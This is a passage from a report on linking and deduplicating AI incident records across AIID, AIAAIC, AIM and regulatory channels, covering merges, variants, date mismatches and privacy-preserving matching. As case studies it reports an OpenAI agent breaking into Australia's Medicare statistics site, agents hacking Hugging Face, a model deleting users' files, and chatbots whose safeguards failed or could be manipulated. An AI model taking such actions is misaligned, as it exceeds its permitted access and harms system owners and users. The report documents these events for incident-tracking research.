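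Editors can't undo a merge through the ordinary interface. If a company named in 30 incidents is mistakenly merged with one named in 12 others, all 42 incidents will refer to the same company, and those references will no longer show which 12 referred to the other. According to the guide, editors should stop, preserve the affected identifiers and avoid creating replacement records, because recovery may require work on the underlying database.

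### Merging incidents

Merging entities changes how many incidents a company appears to have, but not the total number of incidents. Merging incidents lowers that total and moves reports, and an editor must choose one date, title and description.

Mistakes in linking entities can still cause mistakes in linking incidents. If an editor wrongly merged Serve Robotics with Coco, the records of the two bus-shelter crashes in Chicago, dated two days apart, would name the same company. A matching program would then give the pair a higher score, and a reviewer would lose the clearest sign that they were different crashes.

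A false split is fairly simple to correct, because AIID can redirect the retired incident number to the surviving record. Correcting a false merge is harder. To divide Incident 3, an editor would have to sort its reports between the two Boeing crashes and decide what to do with those that cover both. A citation of Incident 3 from before the division might refer to either crash or to both, so no single redirect would work for every reader. The editor could instead keep the old number as a page that lists both new records.

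### Keeping links reversible

A database can make corrections easier by storing links separately from the reports and incidents they connect. *The Agent Incident Registry* does part of this. Its software proposed links based on shared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every one. The registry keeps the curator's decisions and never reuses a record's number, so someone who disagrees with a merge can find the candidates involved.

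A fuller design would record the evidence, date and reviewer for every decision. This invented example shows an editor correcting a report about the Dallas explosion that a colleague had added to the Austin incident:

| Date | Report | Incident | Decision | Evidence | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Dallas article | Austin | Link | Waymo blocked emergency crews | Editor A |
| 9 June | Dallas article | Austin | Withdraw link | Different city and date | Editor B |
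| 9 June | Dallas article | Dallas | Link | Same explosion | Editor B |

The program builds incident records from the links currently in force. Editor B changes the grouping by adding rows, so no data is lost. A researcher can still reproduce the total as it stood on 5 June, and the program can use the withdrawn link to avoid suggesting the same match again.

Storing the reason for each link helps people find other mistakes of the same kind. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that saves a short justification whenever a language model classifies an AIID incident. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and the justifications usually made the flaw understandable. If a matching program's stored reasons showed that it had linked several incidents only because they involved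 Waymo, an editor could search for other links with the same reason. But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so the record should also include the passages it compared.

Even with separate links, some corrections need an editor. Suppose an editor wrongly merges 20 reports about Austin with 10 about Dallas, and colleagues then add five more reports to the combined record. Undoing the merge would return the first 30 to their original groups but leave the other five without a clear place. If each of the five were linked to the specific earlier reports it matched, the program could sort most of them, and an editor would need to read only those that matched reports from both cities.

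## Linking separate events that share a cause

Even when a database assigns every report to the right incident, it needs links between separate incidents to show which failures keep happening. For example, the Serve and Coco robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago need separate records, but someone trying to prevent a third crash would want to know whether both robots failed to detect the glass.

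Separate events that share a cause are harder to link than reports of the same event. Reports of the same event usually agree on at least some of the date, place and people involved. Two events with a shared cause may have none of these in common, and journalists often know least about the cause.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence

The best measurements come from companies that run large computer systems, where engineers investigate failures and record their causes. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1,300 failures in the Microsoft Azure machines that customers use for AI work. It took ten incidents for each of several root causes and grouped the customers' descriptions by meaning. On average, ten incidents with the same cause produced between 4.8 and 7.6 distinct descriptions.

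The same symptom can also have different causes. One customer reported a graphics-processor error that went away after a restart and then came back. Engineers traced it to mismatched versions of driver software, not faulty hardware. An existing tool that looked up similar past incidents and had a language model name the cause was right only 48.1% of the time. Many of its mistakes came from past incidents that read like the new one but were unrelated. Yang and colleagues built a system that instead proposes possible causes and tests them on the customer's machine, but an editor reading about a robotaxi crash cannot run such tests.

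In *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems*, Ghosh, Grover and colleagues (2024) compared two models for linking failures in 610 Microsoft services. One relied mainly on text, and the other also had a map of which services depend on which.

| Pairs of incidents | Precision, mainly text | Recall, mainly text | Precision, with map | Recall, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same service | 59% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
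| Different product groups | 83% | 67% | 94% | 96% |

Within one service, the text model linked almost every pair of incidents, and 59% of its links were correct. The published figures imply that about 55% of all those pairs were true links, so linking every pair would have been almost as precise. Across product groups, the model missed a third of the true links.

Microsoft's engineers also link duplicates and failures that set off other failures, so these results don't measure shared causes alone. About 90% of the linked incidents were created within four hours of each other, whereas an AI failure may recur years later. An equivalent map for AI incidents would have to show which products use which models, and companies often don't disclose that.

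Broce and colleagues planned to use AIID's similarity tool both to catch duplicates and to fill a panel of similar incidents. The tool's 94% accuracy was for matching a report to its own incident, so that figure doesn't measure how often two similar incidents share a cause.

Investigators can still use similar wording to decide where to look. *Taxi* (2026) describes software that groups the steps AI agents take while working. One group contained many searches that had found nothing. Each would have looked ordinary on its own, but the grouping made the pattern visible. Users still had to inspect the group to discover the cause, which was a search tool silently failing on regular expressions, a standard notation for flexible searches.

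### AIID's test for a variant

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the variant when AIID had just over 300 incidents. The paper defines a variant as involving the same AI system as a known incident, having the same causes and producing similar harms. In the 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor loosen the requirement on causes, which need only be substantially similar.

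Atherton and McGregor recommend calling two events "related incidents" if the system is unknown in either event or the mechanisms differ substantially. Related incidents can share an actor, a mechanism, a campaign, a lawsuit or a response, but they caution that this link doesn't prove a common cause.

The two kinds of link would apply to three typical cases as follows.

| Case | Same system? | Similar causes? | Similar harms? | Link |
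|---|---|---|---|---|
| One driving system crashes twice, after sudden braking and after misreading a sign | Yes | No | Yes | Related |
| Two law firms file invented citations from unknown AI tools | Unknown | Possibly | Yes | Related |
| One chatbot harms two users in the same way | Yes, if it hasn't changed | Probably | Yes | Variant |

It is unclear whether the two crashes share a cause, because "sudden braking" describes only what the car did. In AIID's Incident 145, a Tesla mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and a similar error could make a car brake suddenly. In that case, the two crashes might share a fault in the car's perception system. Paeth and colleagues point out that crash reports often lack the technical details an editor would need to identify the cause.

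Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a firm's clients or from which tools are popular. An editor following this guidance would not assume that both firms in the legal case used ChatGPT. The editor can still link the incidents as related, because in both a generative model invented citations that nobody caught before filing. If the firms later named the same product, the editor could reconsider whether one incident is a variant of the other.

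The chatbot case comes closest to passing the whole test, but similar harms can have different causes. One user might have received dangerous advice after a long conversation in which the safeguards stopped working, and the other after presenting the request as fiction. Even when a case passes, editors may create a full incident if treating it as a variant would obscure the people, places or official responses involved. Two deaths that led to separate lawsuits would be strong candidates for separate incidents.

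### More repeats than editors can record

McGregor and colleagues needed the variant because a widely used system can repeat the same failure far more often than editors can write it up. Their example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. AIID had received at least nine reports about the technology, but none described a known case of it misidentifying a Palestinian. If such a case came to light, it could become an incident. If someone then reported every misidentification, writing a full record for each would overwhelm the editors, so they would record the later ones as variants of the first.

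A single AI system can cause the same kind of harm many times, a problem Paeth and colleagues call multiplicity. A translation program can give many people the same offensive or biased translation, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands even if it rarely makes mistakes. If a chatbot had 4 million harmful conversations in a year, recording them at one minute each would take more than 30 years of full-time work.

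Variants reduce the work per event, but someone still has to learn of each event and compare it with the known incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that AIID sometimes uses a single record for a cluster of closely related events when the press treats them as one unfolding story. That saves more time but makes the individual events harder to find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unresolved whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many.

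McGregor and colleagues also proposed a citation format for variants, in which AIID:40.2 would mean variant 2 of AIID's Incident 40. Other databases could use the same format with their own prefix. However, the number depends on a judgment that the variant shares a cause with Incident 40. If an investigation later showed that it didn't, the number would be misleading, and changing it would break existing citations. Giving every event its own number and storing the variant link separately would avoid this problem.

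### Why product names mislead

In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) describe linking incidents by product name as the most obvious approach and the least reliable. The name is the easiest part of the variant test for a program to check, but a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT can draft court filings, write software and talk to distressed teenagers. Most incidents involving the model would be irrelevant to a company that uses it for only one of these tasks, and the most relevant incident might involve a competitor's model doing the same job.

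A product can also change while its name stays the same. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with that name in 2026. Two incidents four years apart could involve the same brand but different models and safeguards. If similar harm occurs after the date of a claimed fix, either the fix didn't work or the new harm has another cause, so an editor should not assume that the old fault has returned.

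### Matching by intended use

Kornilova and colleagues describe a method that compares what people meant to use the systems for. Trustible, a company that sells software for managing AI risks, developed it to find past incidents relevant to its customers' uses of AI. It works in three steps:

1. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before putting the system into use.
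2. For each customer's use of AI, a model reduces the company's own documentation to a similar statement.
3. The program computes embeddings of the statements and finds the incidents whose purposes are most similar to the customer's.

The texts would be hard to compare without the rewriting, because incident reports describe what went wrong but often don't explain what the system was for, and in company documents the purpose is hard to find among details about data handling and approvals. The method borrows from a search technique called Hypothetical Document Embeddings, which turns a question into a plausible answer before searching, because answers tend to resemble other answers more than they resemble questions.

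Kornilova and colleagues give the example of a code-completion tool that produces unlicensed code. A company with a different tool that suggests code to programmers would find this incident because the two tools have the same purpose. The company would need to disclose only what its system is for, not how it works.

Linking incidents by the AI system's purpose finds incidents that a company should consider, but it doesn't establish that they share a cause. Two tools for screening job applicants have the same purpose, but one might reject women because it learned from biased hiring decisions, while the other might reject people because it misreads scanned documents. Such a link is closer to a candidate pair than to a variant.

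The post reports no measure of accuracy, such as precision or recall, and no comparison with matching by product name or by the original text. AIID published the post. Trustible, Kornilova's employer, is one of AIID's sponsors, though the post states that Trustible did not pay for it. Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the generated summaries may misrepresent a system's purpose.

AIID has the data for at least a partial test. Its Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy includes system goals that people identified by hand, and it covered 188 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. A researcher could check the generated purposes against those goals, then ask people who hadn't seen the similarity scores to judge whether the matches were useful.

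### Vulnerabilities and weaknesses in software

Software security separates a flaw in one product from the type of flaw it represents. The CVE list identifies particular vulnerabilities, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness. Neither has an entry for each attack. MITRE, the American nonprofit that maintains CWE, defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product.

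| Level | Software security | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful event | No entry in CVE or CWE | An incident or variant |
| A flaw in one product | A CVE entry | Variant links, but no separate record of the flaw |
| A type of flaw | A CWE entry | Related-incident links, if the events share a mechanism |

CWE has more than 900 weaknesses, arranged from abstract to precise. MITRE's *CVE CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Quick Tips* recommends matching a vulnerability to a precise weakness and using a broader class only if nothing precise fits. Classifying AI incidents requires a similar rule, because a category such as "chatbot gave harmful advice" would cover many unrelated causes.

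According to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one CVE number. AIID's variants, by contrast, must involve the same system. If a fault in one model caused harm through ten different legal products, an editor might reasonably treat the products as ten systems, and the incidents would then be related at most, not variants.

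The CVE rule applies to a vulnerability that developers can fix independently of others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, treating two failures as the same kind if one concrete measure would detect or prevent both. General advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count as a concrete measure.

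By that test, the two law firms' errors are the same kind of failure even though the tools are unknown, because a program that checked every citation before filing could catch both. This is more useful for preventing the next case than knowing whether the firms used the same product. But the answer can depend on the measure. Better sign recognition would prevent only one of the two car crashes, while an attentive safety driver might prevent both.

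The test is also hard to apply consistently. Li and colleagues used it on 738 failed sessions with AI coding agents. A language model first described the main failure in each session and a way to prevent it. Grouping these descriptions by embedding gave 538 kinds of failure, while having a language model group them gave 451. Each kind contained an average of only 1.4 sessions under the first method and 1.6 under the second, and which failures seemed to recur depended partly on the method.

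The comparison with software is also weak because many AI harms don't come from a flaw that someone can locate and patch. Kornilova and colleagues point out that a vulnerability exists in the code even if nobody exploits it. A hiring model trained on biased decisions reproduces its training data as designed, and a model that invents a citation is producing plausible text, as its developers trained it to do. The harm arises when people use such systems for tasks the systems can't do reliably. The comparison fits AI security failures better, such as a support chatbot that attackers can manipulate into handing over customers' accounts.

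### Hiding a recurring failure or inventing one

Grouping events by cause can produce false splits and false merges even if every event has its own correct record. A false split scatters incidents with one cause across several groups. If ten such incidents end up in seven groups, which is within the range Yang and colleagues found for customers' descriptions, no group can contain more than four, so an alert that requires five similar incidents would not go off. Grouping by product name can also separate incidents that share a cause when several products use one faulty model.

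A false merge pools incidents with different causes. Suppose a company's robotaxis block ambulances 12 times in a year, six times because the cars don't recognise an emergency and six times because remote staff respond too slowly. If a database records all 12 as one failure and the company then speeds up its remote staff, the next year's total might fall to six. The fix would seem to have half worked, although it had eliminated one cause and had no effect on the other. If all 12 had different causes, the merged record would show a recurring failure that didn't exist, and engineers could waste months looking for a common defect.

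Chains of links are especially risky here because an event can have several causes. At the Dallas explosion, a Waymo blocked emergency crews, and a remote dispatcher then lost time. Suppose one later incident shared only the first problem and another shared only the second. Both links to Dallas could be correct even though the two later incidents had no cause in common, so a program that grouped all three would create a false pattern.

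*ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a partial safeguard for grouping the failures of AI agents. Its program compares descriptions that include the stated cause and corrective action, and joins similar failures. It then accepts a group of two or more only if:

average similarity within the group − highest similarity to any failure outside it ≥ a chosen margin

With a margin of 0.1, a group with an average similarity of 0.8 would pass if its closest outsider scored 0.6, but not if the outsider scored 0.75. This test can break up loose chains, but it relies on the stated causes being right, and each failure can belong to only one group.

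An incident database could instead record several cause links for each event, along with the evidence for each link. A regulator's finding that two cars had the same software fault would then count for more than an editor's inference from two news stories. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy already does something similar, marking each technical cause as known or potential. However, Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of AIID's taxonomies to the whole database, so a search for a particular cause will miss incidents that nobody has classified.

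## Linking records across databases and official channels

A search of one database also misses every incident recorded only in another. Combining databases fills some of these gaps but duplicates many events, which appear under different ID numbers and sometimes with different dates or boundaries.

### How much the public databases overlap

The best available measure of duplication comes from *SoK* (2024), by May, Krüger and Leich, who downloaded four databases on 2 January 2024. AIAAIC had 1,294 entries, AIID had 632, a map called Where in the World is AI? had 423, and the AI Vulnerability Database had 48. The researchers kept 648 entries about safety or security incidents from 2014 to 2023. The first author then deleted 206 duplicates (32%) by hand, leaving 442.

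The 32% is a share of entries, not events. If no database listed an event twice, each event had one to four entries, and the 206 duplicates would have come from between 69 and 206 events. Between 16% and 47% of the 442 events would then have been in more than one database.

One person made these decisions, and the paper gives no rule for what counted as a duplicate and reports no second check. May and colleagues acknowledge that some entries they deleted because they seemed identical, such as those about automated driving, may have differed slightly. Tesla's driver-assistance systems account for 50 of the 240 incidents in their final dataset, and short descriptions of two Tesla crashes can look much the same. If 20 of the 206 deletions were false merges, the share of duplicates would fall to 29%.

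After a further check for relevance, 240 incidents remained, of which 183 came from AIAAIC and only 27 from AIID. AIID may have recorded more than 27 of them. The researchers say the other databases largely repeat entries in AIAAIC, so the first author probably kept AIAAIC's version of most duplicates.

This comparison did not include AIM, and later studies don't provide an equivalent figure for it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM without removing duplicates between them. It reported most results for each database separately, which limits the double counting. The merged total from Allmendinger and colleagues doesn't isolate the overlap either, because they also removed entries that reported no actual harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) avoided the problem by using only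 AIID, chosen because its data had the most suitable structure.

The databases also copy from each other. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that in May 2024, AIID credited AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of its 657 incidents. Some of the overlap therefore comes from one database passing incidents to the other, which makes it harder to estimate from the overlap how many incidents both missed.

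### Different fields, definitions and groupings

Agarwal and Nene found only six compatible fields in AIID and AIAAIC: the incident's number, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Each database has its own numbering, so a matching program can compare only the other five. The table shows where the details of the Austin ambulance incident would go in each database.

| Detail | AIID | AIAAIC |
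|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 March 2026 | 2026 |
| Company | Waymo, as deployer and developer | Waymo, as deployer and developer |
| Place | Only in the text | A country field, "USA" |
| Name of the system | Only in the text | Its own field |
| Purpose, such as carrying passengers | Only in the text | Its own field |
| People harmed or nearly harmed | Its own field | Only in the text |

AIAAIC's date field holds only a year. If incidents were spread evenly over ten years, agreement on the year would add 3.3 points in a match-weight system, while agreement on the exact day would add almost 12. Waymo had many incidents in 2026, so the company and year would not be enough to identify this one. The program would have to find "Austin" and "ambulance" in the title or description.

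Even a field with the same name in both databases needs cleaning. AIID listed the deployer as "unknown" for 23 incidents in May 2024, and a program should treat that value as a blank. AIAAIC had 424 incidents marked "USA" and 26 marked "USA; Global", and a simple comparison would treat the two labels as different places.

Some records have no counterpart because the databases have different criteria for inclusion. AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* that AIAAIC's entries on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and waste from a Microsoft data centre are not AI incidents. A program that always accepts the closest match would still link these entries to records in AIID.

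AIM is broader still. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) covers a company reorganisation, but its summary also mentions an earlier hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. A text search could easily pair this entry with a record of the hack. The link between them should show that the entry mentions the hack, not that both records describe the same event.

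The databases also group events at different levels. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers users' data losses around the world in one entry. If another database had a separate record for each user, and each record were linked to the OECD entry, transitive closure would merge them all.

Getting the data is a more basic obstacle. AIID publishes weekly copies of its database, and AIAAIC shares a spreadsheet, though it reserves its data on harms for paying members. AIM offers no bulk download. Mengesha and colleagues could export at most 100 results at a time and had to combine files for different periods. Exporting all of AIM's roughly 18,935 entries this way would take at least 190 downloads.

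### Shared article addresses

Allmendinger and colleagues joined records by shared article address, which can connect two records even when their fields disagree. A shared address is strong evidence that two records describe the same event, but its absence means little. Suppose 40 articles cover an event, AIID cites four of them, and AIAAIC cites two. If the citations were picked at random, the chance of sharing at least one article would be only 19%. The real chance is probably higher, because both databases cite prominent outlets more often. The Guardian alone had supplied 143 of AIID's reports by May 2024.

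Suppose 20% of matching records share an address, compared with one in 100,000 non-matching records. A shared address would then add 14.3 points to the match weight, while the lack of one would subtract only 0.3.

Comparing web addresses can also miss true matches or produce false ones. For example, a composite report about Waymos in Austin and Dallas could support a record for each city, and joining those records because they share the report's address would be a false merge. False merges are more likely with AIID, which lets one report belong to several incidents. A program could reduce the risk by ignoring any address that two records in the same database already share, since that database's editors have judged those events to be different.

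One text can also have many web addresses. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) is a story from the news agency AAP, and other papers that carry it would publish it at their own addresses. Mobile versions, archived copies and tracking codes in links create more variants. A program can remove tracking codes and follow redirects, but recognising agency copies requires comparing the text, which is impossible if a page has disappeared and nobody saved it.

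### What regulators receive

The main laws that require AI companies to report incidents send the reports to different offices.

| Law | Who reports | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies behind high-risk systems | National authorities | Duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
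| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | A state office | Starts in 2027 |

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Providers have therefore probably filed few reports under Article 73 so far.

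Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU's two kinds of report go to different bodies, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool harms a patient because of a fault in the general-purpose model behind it. The tool's maker might report to a national authority and the model's developer to the AI Office. One report would be about a medical product and the other about a model, and they could name different companies.

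Reporting deadlines add to the differences between files. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the event, so a prompt report can describe an event from months earlier.

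Many events in the public databases will have no official file. For example, The Next Web describes a dormant wiki that AI agents filled with posts, an event that doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. California's definition is also narrow, covering a loss of control over a model only if the loss causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its own developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe.

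California doesn't require public disclosure of individual reports, but the law provides for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Adding the summary's total to the total from a public database would count some events twice, and nobody outside the state office could tell how many.

### Crash reports from several companies

US road-safety data shows how a regulator can deal with multiple reports of one event. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A car's manufacturer and the operator of its driving system may both have to report the same crash, and either may later update its report.

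Each report in the public data has a number and a version, and a separate field called "Same Incident ID" marks reports of the same crash. If an operator files a report and an update, and the manufacturer files one report, the data could contain three rows with two report numbers and one Same Incident ID. A count of crashes should therefore use the number of distinct Same Incident IDs.

That field links the regulator's reports to each other but not to AIID. The public files also give only the month of a crash and withhold its exact address, so a news article about a minor Waymo collision could match several rows for the same city and month. The Austin ambulance incident would not be in the data if the car hit nothing.

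Duplicate official reports can add useful information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes US records of aircraft hitting wildlife, which come from one central system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that had also arrived from other sources. A linkage system should therefore combine the details of duplicate reports instead of keeping one and deleting the rest.

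### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare site.

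| Date in Australia | What happened | Where a record could exist |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the site between about 4 and 5 am | Server and agent logs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the breach | Internal company file |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | Inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email | Government security file |
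| 24 September | The prime minister announced the breach | News coverage |
| 29 September | News outlets covered OpenAI's apology and planned task force | Follow-up coverage |
| 23 November | A minister released the correspondence | Parliamentary documents |

The first news stories appeared 97 days after the breach, so if only records dated within 45 days of each other are compared, a record dated by the breach would not be matched with one dated by the coverage. It would not be matched with OpenAI's own record either if the company dated that by its discovery of the breach, 54 days after the event.

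The reported dates of the breach also differ. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the breach to 18 June, which is correct in American time. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he gave the date as 18 July. The July date is almost certainly a mistake, but a program that only linked reports of breaches in the same month would treat the two articles as describing different breaches. Time zones affect publication dates too. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) has a timestamp of 23 September in universal time, when it was already 24 September in Australia.

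The wording also differed between channels. In its email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. Politicians and journalists described a hack or breach by an AI agent. A reader would need the website's name or the technical details to be confident that the email and the news reports described the same incident.

It is less clear how many events the disclosure covered. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent's activity might have compromised three other government systems. The failed attempt on the other health agency and the Medicare breach were parts of one task, so they would probably share one record under AIID's rule for a traceable episode. Access to another department during a different task would need its own record, even if OpenAI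 disclosed everything on the same day.

OpenAI's email connected the government's file with the company's, so nobody needed a matching program. But the email went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute took nine days to learn of the breach. Outsiders couldn't connect all the records until ministers released the correspondence.

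### Shared numbers and cross-reference tables

If OpenAI had given the breach a public number in August and put it in the September email, every later document could have cited that number, the way some drug reports in VigiBase cite one another's numbers.

A shared number helps only after someone has recognised that the reports describe the same event. If a journalist, a victim and a company each report it before learning of the others, they may get three numbers that somebody still has to merge. The organisation that issues the numbers would also have to decide what counts as one event, because one number for everything OpenAI disclosed would be too broad for a database that keeps a separate record for each affected department. Companies might also resist a public number for an event they have reported in confidence.

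A cross-reference table lets each database keep its own numbers and groupings. Each row names two records and says how they are related, as in this invented example:

| First record | Second record | Relationship | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, Medicare breach | AIM, Medicare breach | Same event | Same website and date of access |
| AIID, one user's deleted files | AIM, GPT-5.6 deletions | Part of | AIM's entry covers many users |
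| AIID, Hugging Face hack | AIM, OpenAI disbands team | Mentioned in | The hack is background |

Only the first relationship allows a program to count two records as one. The second is useful for finding details, and the third is mostly a sign that a program should not merge the records.

Building this table would take the same kind of search and review as linking within one database, because the 1,200 AIID entries and 7,027 AIM entries that Popchanovska and colleagues used form about 8.4 million pairs. The table would also need regular updates, since AIID retires the numbers of duplicates and AIM can open new entries for old events.

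### Common forms

A common form could give a matching program far more fields to compare, if all of them were filled in. Agarwal and Nene propose a schema with 26 public fields. They found only 5 of these in both AIID and AIAAIC, 13 only in AIAAIC, 2 only in AIID and 6 in neither. The 6 missing from both include the version of the AI system and the cause of the incident.

But the schema would not identify duplicates by itself. It has no field for an incident's ID number in other databases, and it keeps the submitter's list of news sources private, though it includes one public link. The OECD's common reporting framework has a similar weakness, because the details most useful for matching are optional. Making them mandatory might discourage people who don't know the answers, so a form could require either an answer or "unknown".

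Wei and Heim discuss a "federated" arrangement in which governments, companies and nonprofits adopt one reporting standard but run their own systems. This would suit AI better than a single database if regulators must keep some files confidential. But the standard would also need a shared rule for grouping reports.

### Matching confidential files

Confidential files may hold the best evidence for a match. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information and make it available to investigators on request. It also explains how the tools an agent used and its written reasoning can help identify causes. In the Medicare case, timestamps in OpenAI's logs and the website's server logs could have linked the two files almost to the second.

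Privacy-preserving record linkage compares confidential records without revealing their contents. In a common version, two offices agree on a secret key and encode each field in the same way:

1. Each office splits a value into overlapping pairs of characters. "OpenAI" becomes op, pe, en, na and ai.
2. A formula that depends on the key turns each pair into several positions in a long row of zeros, and the office changes those positions to ones. The result is called a Bloom filter.
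3. A third party, which doesn't have the key, compares the two rows. Rows with many ones in the same positions probably came from similar values.

The usual measure is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number in both sets. "Open AI", with a space, produces six pairs, four of which are among the five in "OpenAI". The similarity is (2 × 4)/(5 + 6), or 0.73, and comparing the encoded rows gives roughly the same result. If the offices had encrypted each whole name, the extra space would have made the codes completely different.

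The method can be very accurate with suitable data. Randall, Ferrante and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy-preserving record linkage on large real world datasets*, tested it on more than 26 million hospital admission records from two Australian states and found no difference in linkage quality from ordinary matching on unencrypted details. But hospital records have names, birth dates and addresses in separate fields, and no comparable test exists for AI incident files. Encoded descriptions of events would be much harder to compare, because two offices can describe the same failure in different words.

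The encoding is also open to attack because the same value always produces the same row, so an attacker can guess that the most common row stands for the most common value. Researchers have recovered many frequent surnames from encoded databases in this way. AI incident files would be even more exposed, because only a handful of companies have to report under SB 53 and an attacker would have few names to choose from. Adding random errors to the rows makes guessing harder but makes the comparison less accurate.

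Confirming a match reveals information even if the records are perfectly encoded. If a state office confirmed that a public AIID record matched one of its confidential files, readers would learn that somebody had reported the event, and for most incidents they could work out which company it was. An office that wants to prevent double counting without revealing this could match the records internally and publish only the number of its files that describe events already in AIID.

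## How linkage errors change counts and trends

Linkage errors carry over into any count of incident records, whether from one database or several. Each false split raises the total by one, and each false merge lowers it by one.

Suppose 100 events happen every year. In one year each event produces 1.2 records on average, so the count is 120. The next year, late coverage increases and each event produces 1.6 records on average, so the count rises by a third to 160 even though the number of events hasn't changed. Merging records more often could hide a real increase. If each event produced 0.9 records on average, a year with 133 events would also give a count of about 120.

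The two errors can cancel in the total and still distort every category, as in this invented example:

| Kind of incident | Events | Added by false splits | Lost to false merges | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 60 | 2 | 17 | 45 |
| Chatbot | 40 | 16 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 18 | 100 |

The total is exactly right, but the table's last column would lead a regulator to worry about chatbots first.

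Using shares instead of counts solves only part of this. The OECD's paper on trends in AIM sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. If every theme has the same rate of duplication, the shares are unaffected. But if a theme with 30 of 100 events has two records per event and the others have one, its share rises from 30% to 46%, and the other themes seem to shrink.

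### Why the errors are uneven

Widely reported incidents have more chances to be split into several records. The 962 AIID incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* had between 1 and 58 reports each. If every report after the first had a 5% chance of starting a separate record by mistake, an incident with 58 reports would produce almost three extra records on average, compared with none for an incident with one report.

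Controversial incidents are especially exposed to linkage errors because they tend to have more reports. The 48 incidents with at least one report tagged as a response had 638 reports, about 13 each, compared with about 5 for the whole database. Part of that gap is to be expected, because an incident with more reports is more likely to have one that editors tag. The number of reports also depends on who collects them. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

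AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so false splits depend on when an event is covered as well as how much. Events that lead to lawsuits and official inquiries are the most likely to get a second entry. Since these are often the most serious events, false splits probably exaggerate the share of serious harm.

Events described in little detail are easier to merge by mistake. Two articles that say only that "a chatbot" gave someone harmful advice contain almost nothing to show that they describe different people. A program that relies on similar wording may merge them, although one that adds up match weights may find too little agreement to link them. If the press covers some groups of victims only briefly, false merges will further reduce the counts of groups that the database already underrepresents.

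Duplication rates also vary by country. Kiguba and colleagues report that between 2000 and 2010, duplication rates in VigiBase were 15% for Austria and the Czech Republic and 1% for Denmark. Comparing raw totals would overstate Austria's reports relative to Denmark's by about 16%.

Combined datasets inherit the errors of their largest source. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues identified, 6,129 came only from AIM. If a fifth of those were false splits that their grouping step missed, correcting them would lower the total by about 1,200.

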